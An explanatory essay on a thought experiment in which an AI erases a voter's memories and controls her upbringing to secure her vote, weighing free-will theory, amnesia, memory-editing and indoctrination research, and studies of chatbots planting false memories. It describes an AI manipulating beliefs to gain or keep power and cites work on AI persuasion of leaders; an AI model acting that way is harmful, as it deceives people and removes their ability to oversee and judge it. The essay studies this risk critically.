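# Could an AI steer free choices by erasing memories and controlling upbringing? Manipulation of belief and AI risk

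## The hypothetical and the questions it contains

Philosophers of free will use imagined manipulators to test what a free choice requires. Researchers who study risks from artificial intelligence (AI) worry that a capable system could gain or keep power by changing what people believe and want, without overpowering anyone. The hypothetical combines these concerns in an extreme case, in which an AI erases people's memories, raises them again in an environment it controls, and so brings about the choices it aims for. No existing system can do this. The case is a thought experiment about what would follow if one could.

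The hypothetical has a well-known fictional forerunner in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, where rulers selectively breed a caste called the Deltas and use conditioning and propaganda to make them ideal servants. Adam Bales discusses the Deltas in *Against Willing Servitude* and finds it plausible that treating them as tools for other people's desires impairs their autonomy. His own worry is about humans shaping the desires of AIs, the reverse of the hypothetical. Another practical difference is that the Deltas' rulers start with embryos, while the AI starts with adults who already have a character and opinions to erase.

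### One voter

Mara, an invented voter, is forty-one, drives a bus, and lives in a country where an AI runs the government. She distrusts the AI and has opposed it since it closed the hospital in her town eight years ago.

The AI first erases her memories, so she no longer knows her name, her family, the hospital or her reasons for distrust. The hypothetical leaves open what else changes, such as whether she can still speak and drive, or whether she loses her temper as quickly as before.

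The AI then raises her for fifteen years in a settlement where it selects her teachers, companions, books and news. She learns that the AI governs well and meets nobody who doubts it. The AI does not have to threaten her. It may not even have to lie, since carefully selected true reports could give her the same impression.

The fifteen years end with a referendum on whether the AI should stay in charge. The ballot is secret, the count is honest, and Mara can mark either box. The AI does nothing to her that day. She thinks about the question for a week, talks it over with friends, and votes yes. When someone asks her why, she gives reasons that she believes.

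The AI chose the yes vote as its target before the rearing began, and it arranged the fifteen years to produce that vote. The story deliberately leaves open whether the AI governs well. It may run the country superbly or plunder it, and Mara votes yes in both cases.

*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a gentler way that an AI could come to determine how people vote. People who are tired of deciding hand their decisions, including whom to vote for, to a vastly more intelligent AI and become "happy slaves". The paper concludes that citizens without autonomy cannot vote freely. Mara's case is harder to judge because she makes up her own mind, but does so using beliefs and values that the AI put there. She never agreed to hand over her decisions, and she does not ask the AI how to vote.

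### Three questions

The hypothetical raises the questions of whether the AI could bring about Mara's vote, whether that vote would be free, and what the case implies about the risk from AI. People tend to answer all three together, although an answer to one leaves the others largely open.

Whether the AI could steer Mara's decision is a factual question about memory, upbringing and prediction. Steering a person means reliably getting them to make the decision the AI has chosen. An AI that raised the chance of Mara saying yes from 50 to 60 percent would have influenced her without steering her.

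Whether the vote would be free is a different kind of question, as variations on one historical decision show. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw early-warning satellites report five missiles heading for the Soviet Union, and he did not pass the report up the chain of command. The forum post *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* imagines three versions of this event. In the first, observers know that Petrov would have decided differently if he had eaten eggs that morning instead of porridge. In the second, somebody serves him the porridge on purpose to settle his decision. In the third, a man with a gun forces him to keep quiet. The porridge has the same effect on Petrov whether or not anyone planned it, but it looks like manipulation only if someone did. The post argues that another party's knowledge cannot by itself remove Petrov's free will, and that the problem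 arises when someone uses that knowledge to pick the outcome.

A second forum post, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, goes further. It argues that the better an observer can model a person, the less sense it makes to speak of that person's agency, because even the person's deepest desires have earlier causes. Both posts assume that an advanced AI could predict and influence people, but they disagree about how this would affect freedom.

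The risk depends on power, because an AI kept in office by steered votes holds that office whether or not philosophers consider the votes free. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats persuasion as a useful skill for an AI agent pursuing its own goals, because such an agent would depend on human industry for energy and hardware. In a government or company with a strong hierarchy, it would only need to influence the leaders. The paper's examples are less extreme than Mara's case and require neither erased memories nor a controlled upbringing. In one, an AI offers a dictator technological advantages in return for cooperation. In another, it nudges someone who is already hesitating between two actions.

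### The argument in five premises

The worry behind the hypothetical can take the form of an argument:

1. Erasure removes whatever in a person would resist the AI.
2. Controlled rearing then fixes the person's beliefs and values.
3. Whoever fixes a person's beliefs and values can steer that person's choices.
4. Steered choices can look free, both to the chooser and to observers.
5. Approval from steered people is therefore no evidence that the AI is good.

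Values here are the lasting preferences and commitments that guide a person's choices, as distinct from beliefs about what is true. Mara may believe that the AI has cut crime, and she may value order above self-government. Changing either the belief or the value could change her vote.

Premises 1 to 3 concern human psychology, and evidence could count against each of them. Mara's distrust might remain after the memories that caused it are erased. People raised in the same controlled settlement might still care about different things. And two people with the same beliefs and values might vote differently because one of them slept badly or heard a good speech.

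Premise 4 requires only that nobody could detect the AI's influence by looking, so it is compatible with the view that Mara really does choose freely. An observer at the polling station sees a secret ballot and no threats, and Mara finds reasons she accepts when she examines her own choice. Her contentment would not reveal the AI's influence either, because a brainwashed person would by definition be happy about the brainwashing in hindsight, as *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* remarks.

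Premise 5 is a claim about evidence, and probability theory makes it exact. An observation supports a hypothesis only if the observation is likelier when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Let G stand for "the AI governs well" and Y for "the voter approves". Then:

odds of G after the vote = odds of G before the vote × P(Y | G) / P(Y | not G)

Suppose unsteered voters approve of a good AI 80 percent of the time and of a bad one 30 percent of the time. An observer who starts at even odds and sees one such voter approve should move to odds of about 2.7 to 1 that the AI is good, or a probability of 73 percent. Now suppose the AI steers voters so that they approve 99 percent of the time whether it is good or bad. The fraction equals 1, and the observer stays at 50 percent. The strict wording, "no evidence", depends on the two approval rates being equal. If good AIs secured approval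 slightly more often than bad ones, a steered vote would still be weak evidence that the AI is good.

### Positions on free will

Premise 4 uses the word "free", whose meaning philosophers have long disputed. They generally use "free will" to mean a kind of control over one's choices and actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) gives two common accounts of this control, that the person was able to choose otherwise or that the person is the source of the action. Many philosophers require both.

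Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. If it is true and a shop clerk steals twenty pounds from the till, then a complete description of the world a century before his birth, together with the laws, entails the theft. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) states that determinism implies nothing about whether finite beings can know the laws or use them to forecast events, so the theft need not have been predictable by anyone. An AI might therefore predict Mara very well even if her world involves some chance, or fail to predict her even if it is deterministic.

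Compatibilism is the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. To a compatibilist, the clerk may well have stolen freely, since he wanted the money, thought it over, and acted without anyone forcing him. Earlier compatibilists such as Thomas Hobbes and David Hume took "he could have done otherwise" to mean that if he had chosen to leave the money, he would have left it. The standard counterexample, which builds on an argument by the philosopher Keith Lehrer, is Luke, an agoraphobic man whose fear prevents him from even choosing to go outside. He would still go out if he chose to, so the conditional is true of him even though he can't make that choice. The conditional therefore describes freedom to act at best, not freedom to choose. Mara easily passes the conditional test, because her refusal would have counted if she had given one. Luke's case raises the further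 question of whether she was able to choose to refuse.

Incompatibilism is the view that free will and determinism cannot both exist. On this view, if the world before the clerk's birth settled that he would steal the money, he was not free to leave it. The best-known support for incompatibilism is the Consequence Argument, which Carl Ginet and Peter van Inwagen worked out in the 1960s and 1970s. If determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the remote past. Neither the laws nor the remote past is up to us, so our acts are not up to us either. David Lewis answered that the argument relies on an ambiguity. He found it incredible that the clerk could break a law of nature, but he accepted the weaker claim that the clerk could have done something such that, had he done it, some law would have been broken.

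Libertarianism, in this debate, is incompatibilism plus the belief that people sometimes choose freely. A libertarian thinks the clerk could have left the money in the till even with exactly the same past and the same laws of nature. Thomas Reid, who defended this view, held that a choice belongs to whoever causes it. He wrote in 1788 that if some other being determines a person's will, "the determination is the act and deed of that being". His remark closely fits the case of Mara and the AI. Modern incompatibilists have used similar cases to build a general argument against compatibilism, called the manipulation argument.

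In *Free Will Skepticism in Law and Society*, Caruso, Shaw and Pereboom describe scepticism about free will as a family of views that take seriously the possibility that nobody has the control needed to deserve blame or praise, punishment or reward. A sceptic could let a court detain the clerk to protect shopkeepers and still deny that he deserves to suffer. Hard determinists are sceptics because they accept determinism and think it rules out free will. Others think free will is impossible for creatures like us, whether or not determinism is true. On either view, Mara votes without free will, but so does everyone else, so a sceptic who objects to her treatment has to object on other grounds.

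Philosophers lean towards compatibilism about free will, but the question isn't settled. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked English-speaking philosophers around the world for their views. Of the 1,758 respondents listed on PhilPapers' results page, *Free will*, 59 percent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19 percent libertarianism, and 11 percent the view that there is no free will.

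Autonomy is perhaps more relevant to Mara's case than freedom of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes the two. Freedom of action is the ability to act without constraint, while autonomy concerns whether the desires behind the act are independent and authentically one's own. A prisoner who longs for home cannot act on that desire, while a woman whom a sect has drilled since childhood may be free to leave and never want to. One influential test of autonomy, proposed by Harry Frankfurt, is whether people endorse their desires when they reflect on them. Critics reply that manipulation can distort the reflection as much as the desire, and some of them look instead at how the person came to have the desire.

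### The claim that choice would become empty

Some writers on AI overlook these distinctions. The forum post *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* opens with its author admitting to being confused. It describes a superintelligence, an AI far superior to any human or group of humans, that would manipulate people so well that "any 'choice' humanity faces will be predetermined". This is an opinion, and the post offers no experiment or proof to support it.

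"Predetermined" can mean that the past and the laws of nature settle a choice. One reply to the post observes that in a deterministic universe this is already true of every choice. The word can also mean that some agent chooses the outcome beforehand and brings it about, as the AI does with Mara's vote. The other replies mostly contest this stronger claim. An AI able to manipulate people might have no aim of doing so, if its designers built it that way. It might have preferences about large matters but none about small ones, such as whether a man sips his water now or three seconds later. One respondent suspects that chaos, the growth of tiny differences into large ones, would put some human affairs beyond the control of any finite intelligence. That would undermine premise 3 even if the AI had fixed all of a voter's beliefs and values.

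## What erasing memories would and would not remove

Premise 1 is that erasure removes whatever in a person would resist the AI. Mara would resist out of distrust, which she could hold in several forms of memory. Brain damage can destroy one kind of long-term memory and spare another, which is partly why psychologists distinguish between them. Erasing Mara's memory of the hospital's closure might therefore leave much of her opposition in place.

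### Kinds of memory

Episodic memory is memory of events in one's own life, and recalling such an event feels like living through it again. Mara uses it when she pictures the morning she found the hospital doors locked. Semantic memory is knowledge of facts, without that feeling. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* describes this as the difference between remembering and knowing. Mara's knowledge that the AI closed the hospital is semantic, like her knowledge of the capital of France. Procedural memory holds skills, such as driving a bus, which people learn by repetition and use without having to think.

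A conditioned emotion is a learned reaction to something that has accompanied pain or pleasure in the past. For example, Mara's stomach might tighten whenever she hears the AI's voice, even if she recalls no particular occasion behind the reaction. Values fit none of these categories neatly. Her preference for self-government may rest partly on facts she has learned, partly on feelings and partly on temperament. Lieberman (2003) similarly proposed that people build different types of political attitudes from different forms of memory.

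### What people with amnesia keep

Retrograde amnesia is the loss of memories from before an injury, and anterograde amnesia is the inability to form lasting new ones. The AI needs Mara to have complete retrograde amnesia and no anterograde amnesia, because it has to teach her for fifteen years. The most famous amnesia patient kept most older memories but could form almost no lasting new ones.

The neurosurgeon William Scoville treated Henry Molaison's severe epilepsy by removing the inner part of both temporal lobes, including the hippocampus. Afterwards Molaison, long known to researchers as H.M., could hold information for about thirty seconds but could not form lasting memories, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*. He lost only some of his older memories, including the death of a favourite uncle three years before the surgery. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde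 and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* reports that his personality and general knowledge survived.

He could also learn new skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, and he improved over three days without remembering that he had tried it before. Many textbooks take this as proof that skill and factual knowledge are separate. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* objects that Molaison heard the instructions again each time and used them. If so, an AI that erased every fact Mara knows might also damage her driving.

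The amnesia of Kent Cochrane, or K.C., is closer to what the AI would need. *Memory as Social Glue* describes how, after a motorcycle accident in 1981, he could no longer relive events from any part of his life but kept most of the facts he had learned before the crash, about himself as well as the world. *Content-specific vulnerability of recent episodic memories in Alzheimer's disease* reports that he could also learn new facts, though slowly. An erasure like his would leave Mara knowing that the AI closed the hospital, and she could still oppose the AI for that reason.

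K.C.'s character did change after his accident, from a thrill-seeking extravert, as he and others described his earlier self, to someone calm and reserved. But the crash had damaged many parts of his brain, including the amygdala, which is important for emotion, so losing his episodic memories may not be what changed him. *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* reports that he could still update his knowledge of his own traits. K.R., an Alzheimer's patient who had trouble learning new facts as well as recalling events, could not. People seem to know what they are like from stored facts about themselves, without having to recall particular events. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* reviews several studies in which patients lost episodic memory with no real effect on how they judged their own character. One of them,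 W.J., had forgotten her whole first semester at university after a head injury.

Clive Wearing, a British conductor and musicologist, lost his hippocampus to a viral infection in 1985. He has almost no episodic memory and often believes he has just woken from a coma. His semantic memory is largely intact. He still played the piano after the infection, and he greeted his wife with joy each time she entered the room. His devotion to her did not depend on recalling their life together.

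Losing episodic memory seems to impair thinking about the future. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* reports that K.C. appeared unable to imagine his own future. When someone asked Molaison in 1992 what he would do the next day, he answered "whatever is beneficial". Just after the erasure, Mara might be unable to imagine life under one government or another. But by the time of the referendum she would have fifteen years of new episodic memories, if the erasure left her able to form them.

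### Attitudes without the memories behind them

In *Do alcoholic Korsakoff's syndrome patients acquire affective reactions?*, Johnson, Kim and Risse (1985) tested what happens to an attitude when its cause is forgotten, which none of these cases shows directly. The patients had Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking. Five minutes after hearing unfamiliar melodies, they preferred those melodies to new ones as much as healthy people did, although they were much worse at recognising which ones they had heard.

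The second experiment is closer to Mara's situation. The same patients saw photographs of two men, with invented life stories portraying one as good and the other as bad. About twenty days later they could recall almost nothing of the stories, yet 78 percent preferred the good man, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Their ratings were less extreme than those of the comparison groups, so forgetting may have weakened the attitude without removing it.

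Learned fear can also outlast knowledge of its cause. Bechara, Tranel and colleagues (1995), in *Double dissociation of conditioning and declarative knowledge relative to the amygdala and hippocampus in humans*, sounded a loud horn after certain colours or tones. A patient with damage to both hippocampi began to sweat slightly at those colours or tones but could not say which ones had come before the horn. A patient with damage to both amygdalae could identify them but did not react this way. Erasing what Mara knows about the AI could therefore leave her tense whenever she hears it speak, and a different operation could remove the tension but leave the knowledge.

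The evidence is weaker for attitudes that people form through their own choices. Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001), in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, asked twelve amnesic patients and twelve people of similar age to rank fifteen art prints. Each participant then chose between two pairs of prints, their own fourth and tenth favourites or their sixth and twelfth, and later ranked all fifteen again. After a choice, people usually like what they chose more and what they rejected less. The gap between chosen and rejected prints widened by 2.33 places among the patients and 1.98 among the others. When the patients correctly recognised a print as part of the choice, they correctly identified whether they had chosen or rejected it 44 percent of the time, no better than chance, compared with 91 percent for the other group.

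Other researchers noticed a flaw in the method that weakens this evidence that a forgotten act can reshape a preference. Suppose a woman slightly prefers print A to print B but, because rankings are imprecise, ranks them equally. She then chooses A, which reveals the preference she had all along. When she ranks the prints again, A is likely to come out ahead even if her preference has not changed. Researchers can correct for this by having some participants rank everything twice before they choose, since a choice that comes last cannot have affected the rankings.

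Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, added that control and tested twelve patients with mild cognitive impairment, using holiday destinations instead of prints. The gap widened strongly, as it had in 2001. But for choices the patients had forgotten, it widened no more than in the control, where they chose last. Only remembered choices shifted preferences, in both patients and healthy people. These patients had much milder amnesia than Lieberman's, so the two experiments did not test quite the same thing, but the 2001 result is now weak evidence by itself.

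The same flaw cannot explain the result with the two photographs, because the experimenters decided which man was good. But this is a modest finding about first impressions of strangers. Mara has distrusted the AI for eight years and has had many more occasions to form feelings about it, so erasing her memories of the events would probably not remove all of those feelings.

### Interfering with particular memories

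The AI would aim to erase particular memories, whereas injuries and infections destroy memories indiscriminately. Its targets would be "engrams", the lasting physical changes that experiences leave behind. *Memory engram stability and flexibility* traces the term to Richard Semon, who used it in 1904. Researchers have since altered particular engrams in animals, and a few have tried to weaken particular memories in people.

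Much of this work relies on reconsolidation, the process by which a recalled memory must stabilise again to last. Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000), in *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval*, taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with an electric shock. They later played the tone again, then injected the amygdala with a drug that blocks the production of new proteins. The next day the rats froze far less at the tone. Rats that received the drug without first hearing the tone stayed afraid, so the reminder had made the memory vulnerable to the drug.

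That drug is too toxic to give to people, so Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet (2009), in *Beyond extinction*, used propranolol, a common blood-pressure medicine. Volunteers learned to expect a shock with a picture of a spider, then took the drug before a reminder. The next day, the picture no longer made them startle in fear, but they still expected the shock. Attempts at replication have since gone badly. Bos, Beckers and Kindt (2014), in *Noradrenergic blockade of memory reconsolidation*, failed to reduce fear with the same drug, and Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020), in *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, found no lasting benefit from a drug-free version in which people unlearn the fear soon after a reminder.

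In *An electroconvulsive therapy procedure impairs reconsolidation of episodic memories in humans* (2014), Kroes, Tendolkar and colleagues studied episodic memory in volunteers who were already receiving electroconvulsive therapy for depression, in which doctors use an electric current to trigger a brief seizure under anaesthetic. Each patient watched two upsetting stories as slide shows. A week later, the researchers reminded them of one story just before the treatment. The next day, the patients did much worse on questions about that story than about the other. Other patients, tested soon after the seizure, showed no such loss, which fits the idea that the seizure had stopped the memory from restabilising.

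Researchers have even created a false memory in mice. Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, altered mice so that the brain cells active while the mice explored one box would later respond to light. They then shocked the mice in a second box while shining light on those cells. When the mice returned to the first box, where they had never been shocked, they froze in fear. The method required gene manipulation and an optical fibre in the brain, and it tied a simple fear to a place.

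A gentler method can change people's feelings separately from their recall. In *Effects of a Semantically Irrelevant Virtual Reality Experience on Memory and Emotion*, people watched a house fire and then had an unrelated experience in virtual reality. The virtual reality experience improved their emotions without significantly changing how accurately they remembered the fire.

All the reconsolidation methods depend on reminding the person of the memory. The one that worked on people's memories of episodes weakened their memory of a slide show they had seen a week earlier. Mara's distrust involves eight years of trips to a more distant hospital, arguments with friends and evenings watching the news. The AI would have to find and reactivate each of these memories, or use a method that nobody has invented yet.

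### False memories planted with AI

Current AI systems can't erase memories, but they can distort them, as people could long before AI. In the 1990s the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues convinced a quarter of their participants that they had once got lost in a shopping mall as children, and a later replication reached 35 percent. A combined analysis of eight such studies, with 423 participants, found false memories in 30 percent of cases. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) cites these figures in its review of earlier work.

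Their own experiment used a chatbot as a police interviewer. Two hundred people watched a silent video of a shop robbery, and most of them then answered 25 questions, five of which contained a falsehood. One of the five was about a security camera near where the robbers had parked their car, although the robbers had come on foot. One group answered on a survey form, another answered to a scripted chatbot, and a third answered to a chatbot built on a large language model, which the researchers had instructed to agree with people's answers and elaborate on them. A control group was not given the questions. The table gives the share of the five false details that people in each group later reported as true.

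| Group | Straight away | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions beforehand | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The language-model chatbot distorted participants' memories the most, and the distortion lasted the week. The gap between the chatbot and control groups still shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16, because the control group, which had no interviewer, became less accurate over time. The chatbot also had an unusual advantage, since participants believed it was a police system that knew what had happened.

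Pictures can have a similar effect. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues showed 200 people 24 photographs, let them play Pac-Man for two minutes, and then showed them a second set. One group saw the originals again. For the other groups, AI had edited half of the photographs, turned them into short videos, or both. The edits included adding a military vehicle and changing a bride's expression. People who saw the originals twice misremembered 19 percent of the details tested, compared with 31 percent for those who saw edited photographs and 39 percent for those who saw videos of edited photographs. Because people saw both versions within minutes, some of the errors may be confusion over which version a detail came from.

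Later experiments use more realistic kinds of deception. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article. Discussing it with a chatbot that slipped in falsehoods produced more false memories than reading a misleading summary. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* notes that participants were tested immediately, had no personal stake in the article and could not consult other sources. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 participants read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-written police report on it. Errors in the report impaired their memory of the incident and changed how they saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the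 police. Asking them to look for errors, or showing them police body-camera footage, largely prevented this. The team's May 2026 conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, more cautiously calls the protection partial.

AI can also make people forget where an idea came from without trying to deceive them. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people thought up ideas and wrote them out, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they were worse at identifying their own contributions if they had used the chatbot, and worst if they had used it for only one of the two steps. They also tended to overestimate their accuracy. An AI that wanted Mara to think its ideas were hers might partly succeed just by working with her.

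All these experiments concern details of a video, photograph or text that participants had seen minutes or days before. None removed a memory that mattered to someone, and none tested whether the false details changed a political opinion. Mara's settlement would also lack the safeguards that helped in 2026, since the AI controls the footage and nobody would ask her to look for errors.

### Whether the erased person is still Mara

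In a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, John Locke held that a person extends as far back as her consciousness of past thoughts and actions. On the usual reading, this is a test of memory, so if the woman who wakes after the erasure can remember nothing Mara did, she is a different person in the same body, and Mara never votes in the referendum.

Thomas Reid raised a difficulty for this view. An old general remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer, and the officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, yet the general is not the same person as the boy. Later philosophers revised the theory to require only an overlapping chain of memories, which links the general to the boy through the officer.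 This does not help Mara, because a complete erasure breaks the chain.

People who live with a changed relative seem to judge identity more by moral character than by memory. Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, surveyed 248 family members of patients with frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour, Alzheimer's disease, which mainly damages memory, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly damages movement. Families saw the largest change of identity in frontotemporal dementia. Across the diseases, changes in moral traits such as honesty and compassion best predicted whether families felt that a patient was no longer the same person, and memory loss had no measurable effect. The survey does not refute Locke, because a wife who says that her husband is not the man she married rarely means that he has ceased to exist. But it suggests that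 Mara's sister would still recognise her if Mara woke without her memories but was as stubborn and kind as before.

This is a problem for premise 1. If the erasure spares the traits by which Mara's sister would recognize her, it may also spare some of what made Mara oppose the AI. If it removes those traits, the AI has come close to replacing one voter with another rather than changing Mara's mind.

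### What premise 1 needs

If the AI erased only Mara's episodic memories, she would still know that it closed the hospital. To remove the reasons she could give, the AI would have to erase her semantic memory too. To remove everything in her that would resist, it would also have to alter her conditioned emotions and her values. It would have to preserve her language, reasoning and ability to learn so that it could raise her again. No known injury or treatment does all of this. Philosophers have imagined an even more selective operation in the case of Sweet Sally, who loses her values but keeps her memories.

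The AI might succeed while erasing less. Suppose it erased what Mara knows about its record but left her with a vague dislike of its voice. She could no longer explain the dislike, even to herself, and might stop feeling it after some years of good experiences. Premise 1 as stated would be false in this case, because something in her would still resist. The argument would then depend on whether fifteen years of controlled rearing could overcome that resistance.

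## How far a controlled upbringing fixes beliefs and choices

Premise 2 is that controlled rearing fixes a person's beliefs and values. After the erasure, the AI has fifteen years to give Mara new ones, and it may also have to wear down any dislike of it that remains. Nobody has brought up a person this way, although B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* imagines a community planned along similar lines. But governments have rewritten schoolbooks and run youth movements to change what a generation believes, and researchers have measured some of the effects. Biologists have controlled upbringing more tightly in animals, rearing genetically identical ones in almost identical conditions.

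Saying that a controlled upbringing "fixes" Mara's beliefs could mean that it determines everything she believes and values, or only the few attitudes that decide her vote. If people raised in the same conditions turn out different, that is strong evidence against the broad claim but much weaker evidence against the narrow one, because people can differ in temper, taste and ambition and still all believe that the earth is round.

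### Germans who grew up under the Nazis

Under the Nazis, German schools taught the importance of race across the curriculum, not only in biology. Young people also had to join the Hitler Youth, whose official training handbook spent 45 of its 105 pages on racial ideology. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) looked for the effects half a century later. It used national surveys from 1996 and 2006 to compare 5,300 respondents of German descent, in 264 towns and cities, by decade of birth.

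The surveys included seven questions about Jews, answered on a scale from 1 to 7. Voigtländer and Voth counted someone as a committed anti-Semite only if they answered 6 or 7 on each of three questions, including whether Jews have too much influence in the world. About 10 percent of people born in the 1930s met this standard, compared with 3.6 percent of everyone else. After adjustment for education and other characteristics, the gap was 5.8 percentage points. Compared only with other people born before 1950, it was 3.9 points.

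If 3.6 percent would have been committed anti-Semites anyway, these figures suggest that a Nazi upbringing converted only roughly 6 percent of the rest (5.8 divided by 96.4). But the standard for being "committed" is strict, and milder prejudice rose too. Across all seven questions, people born in the 1930s scored on average 0.35 points higher than the others, who averaged 3.15.

The effect in 1945 may have been much larger. By the time of the surveys, these people had lived for more than fifty years under governments that rejected Nazism, whereas Mara votes as soon as her upbringing ends. Some of the most fanatical had also died young. Voigtländer and Voth found no excess of committed anti-Semites among men born in the 1920s, and they suggest that many of the most fanatical volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had very high casualties.

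Indoctrination worked best where the adults already agreed with it. Being born in the 1930s raised the chance of being a committed anti-Semite by about 4.3 percentage points in places where parties with an exclusively anti-Jewish programme had won no votes in parliamentary elections between 1890 and 1912. The same estimates imply an increase of about 8.3 points where those parties had averaged a tenth of the vote. The AI chooses Mara's neighbours, so it could surround her with people who already admire it, but it would still have to work with whatever remained of her temperament and values after the erasure.

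Children born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation, which weakens the comparison. Voigtländer and Voth credit the schools and youth organisations partly because local differences in radio ownership, cinema seats and party membership did not predict the extra anti-Semitism. They argue by elimination because Nazi schooling reached every town, so they could not compare towns with and without it.

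### A new textbook in China

A change of textbook allows a cleaner comparison, because students only a year apart can be taught from different books. Between 2004 and 2010, Chinese provinces introduced a new politics curriculum in different years for pupils entering senior high school. The education ministry wanted schooling to form "a correct worldview" in students. Pupils who had started a year earlier kept the old books until they graduated. For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces in 2013.

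The researchers measured how opinions differed between neighbouring year groups in provinces that had just switched to the new books, and compared this with the difference between the same year groups elsewhere. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between provinces and any nationwide drift in opinion. The new books said that the government's authority rests on the rule of law, distinguished "orderly" from "disorderly" political participation, and warned that markets left alone cause inequality and instability.

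Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery less common, rated China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. The books moved these attitudes by around 10 to 20 percent of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary, so the two groups' answers still overlapped almost completely.

Cantoni and colleagues also calculated a persuasion rate, the share of people won over among those who would otherwise have lacked the view the government wanted. The median across all the questions was 8 percent, so on a typical question the new books did not persuade most of these students. The rate was above 20 percent for more than a quarter of the questions, so some views were much easier to teach than others.

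The government failed to achieve some of its aims. Students' sense of national and ethnic identity did not change significantly, and their support for protecting the environment fell slightly, perhaps because they saw environmental protection as a threat to economic growth. Their behaviour changed less consistently than their opinions. Students taught from the new books were less likely to have bought stocks or bonds, but they were not significantly more active in politics or more likely to have worked with students from ethnic minorities.

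Of the students surveyed, 65 percent rated their trust in local government at 3 or lower on a scale of 5, which suggests they were unlikely to be just giving answers they had learned were safe. The new books also had no effect on trust in banks, foreign investors and other non-governmental bodies, so they had not just made students more agreeable. The low response rate of 18.6 percent is another concern, but when the researchers later surveyed 347 students who had not replied the first time, the effect had the same direction in 8 of 12 categories.

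Both sets of books came from the same government, and students who used the old ones had also grown up under its schools and censors. The 8 percent therefore measures the effect of one revision, not of the whole upbringing. A comparison with people raised outside China might show a far larger effect, but that effect would be much harder to attribute to schooling.

### What twins show about upbringing

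Neither study explains why the same schooling influences some people and not others. Genes may be part of the reason, and erasing Mara's memories would not change hers. Researchers study genetic influence by estimating heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is due to differences in their genes.

The usual method compares identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds normally grow up together. Suppose that genes and the environment the twins share simply add up. The correlation between identical twins, which measures how alike they are, then equals the whole genetic share plus the shared-environment share. The correlation between fraternal twins equals half the genetic share plus the shared-environment share. Subtracting one from the other gives:

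genetic share = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation)

shared-environment share = 2 × fraternal correlation − identical correlation

remainder = 1 − identical correlation

The remainder covers experiences that only one twin had, along with measurement error. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) quotes correlations from an earlier study that can serve as an example. Right-wing authoritarianism here means a preference for order, convention and collective security, and social dominance orientation a preference for ranking some groups above others. The last three columns show the results of applying the formulas to those correlations.

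| Attitude | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Genes | Shared environment | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-wing authoritarianism | 0.88 | 0.60 | 56% | 32% | 12% |
| Social dominance orientation | 0.66 | 0.62 | 8% | 58% | 34% |

These estimates are less reliable than they appear. People tend to marry those who share their politics, so fraternal twins are more alike genetically than the formulas assume, and the formulas overestimate the influence of shared environment. When the earlier study corrected for this, its estimate of that influence shrank, and most of what remained came from sources other than the parents, such as friends the twins had in common. Other studies put the genetic share of social dominance orientation at about 30 percent, well above the 8 percent in the table.

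Critics have also argued that twin studies overstate the influence of genes, because people may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) tested purely environmental explanations for why twins have similar politics and found little support for them.

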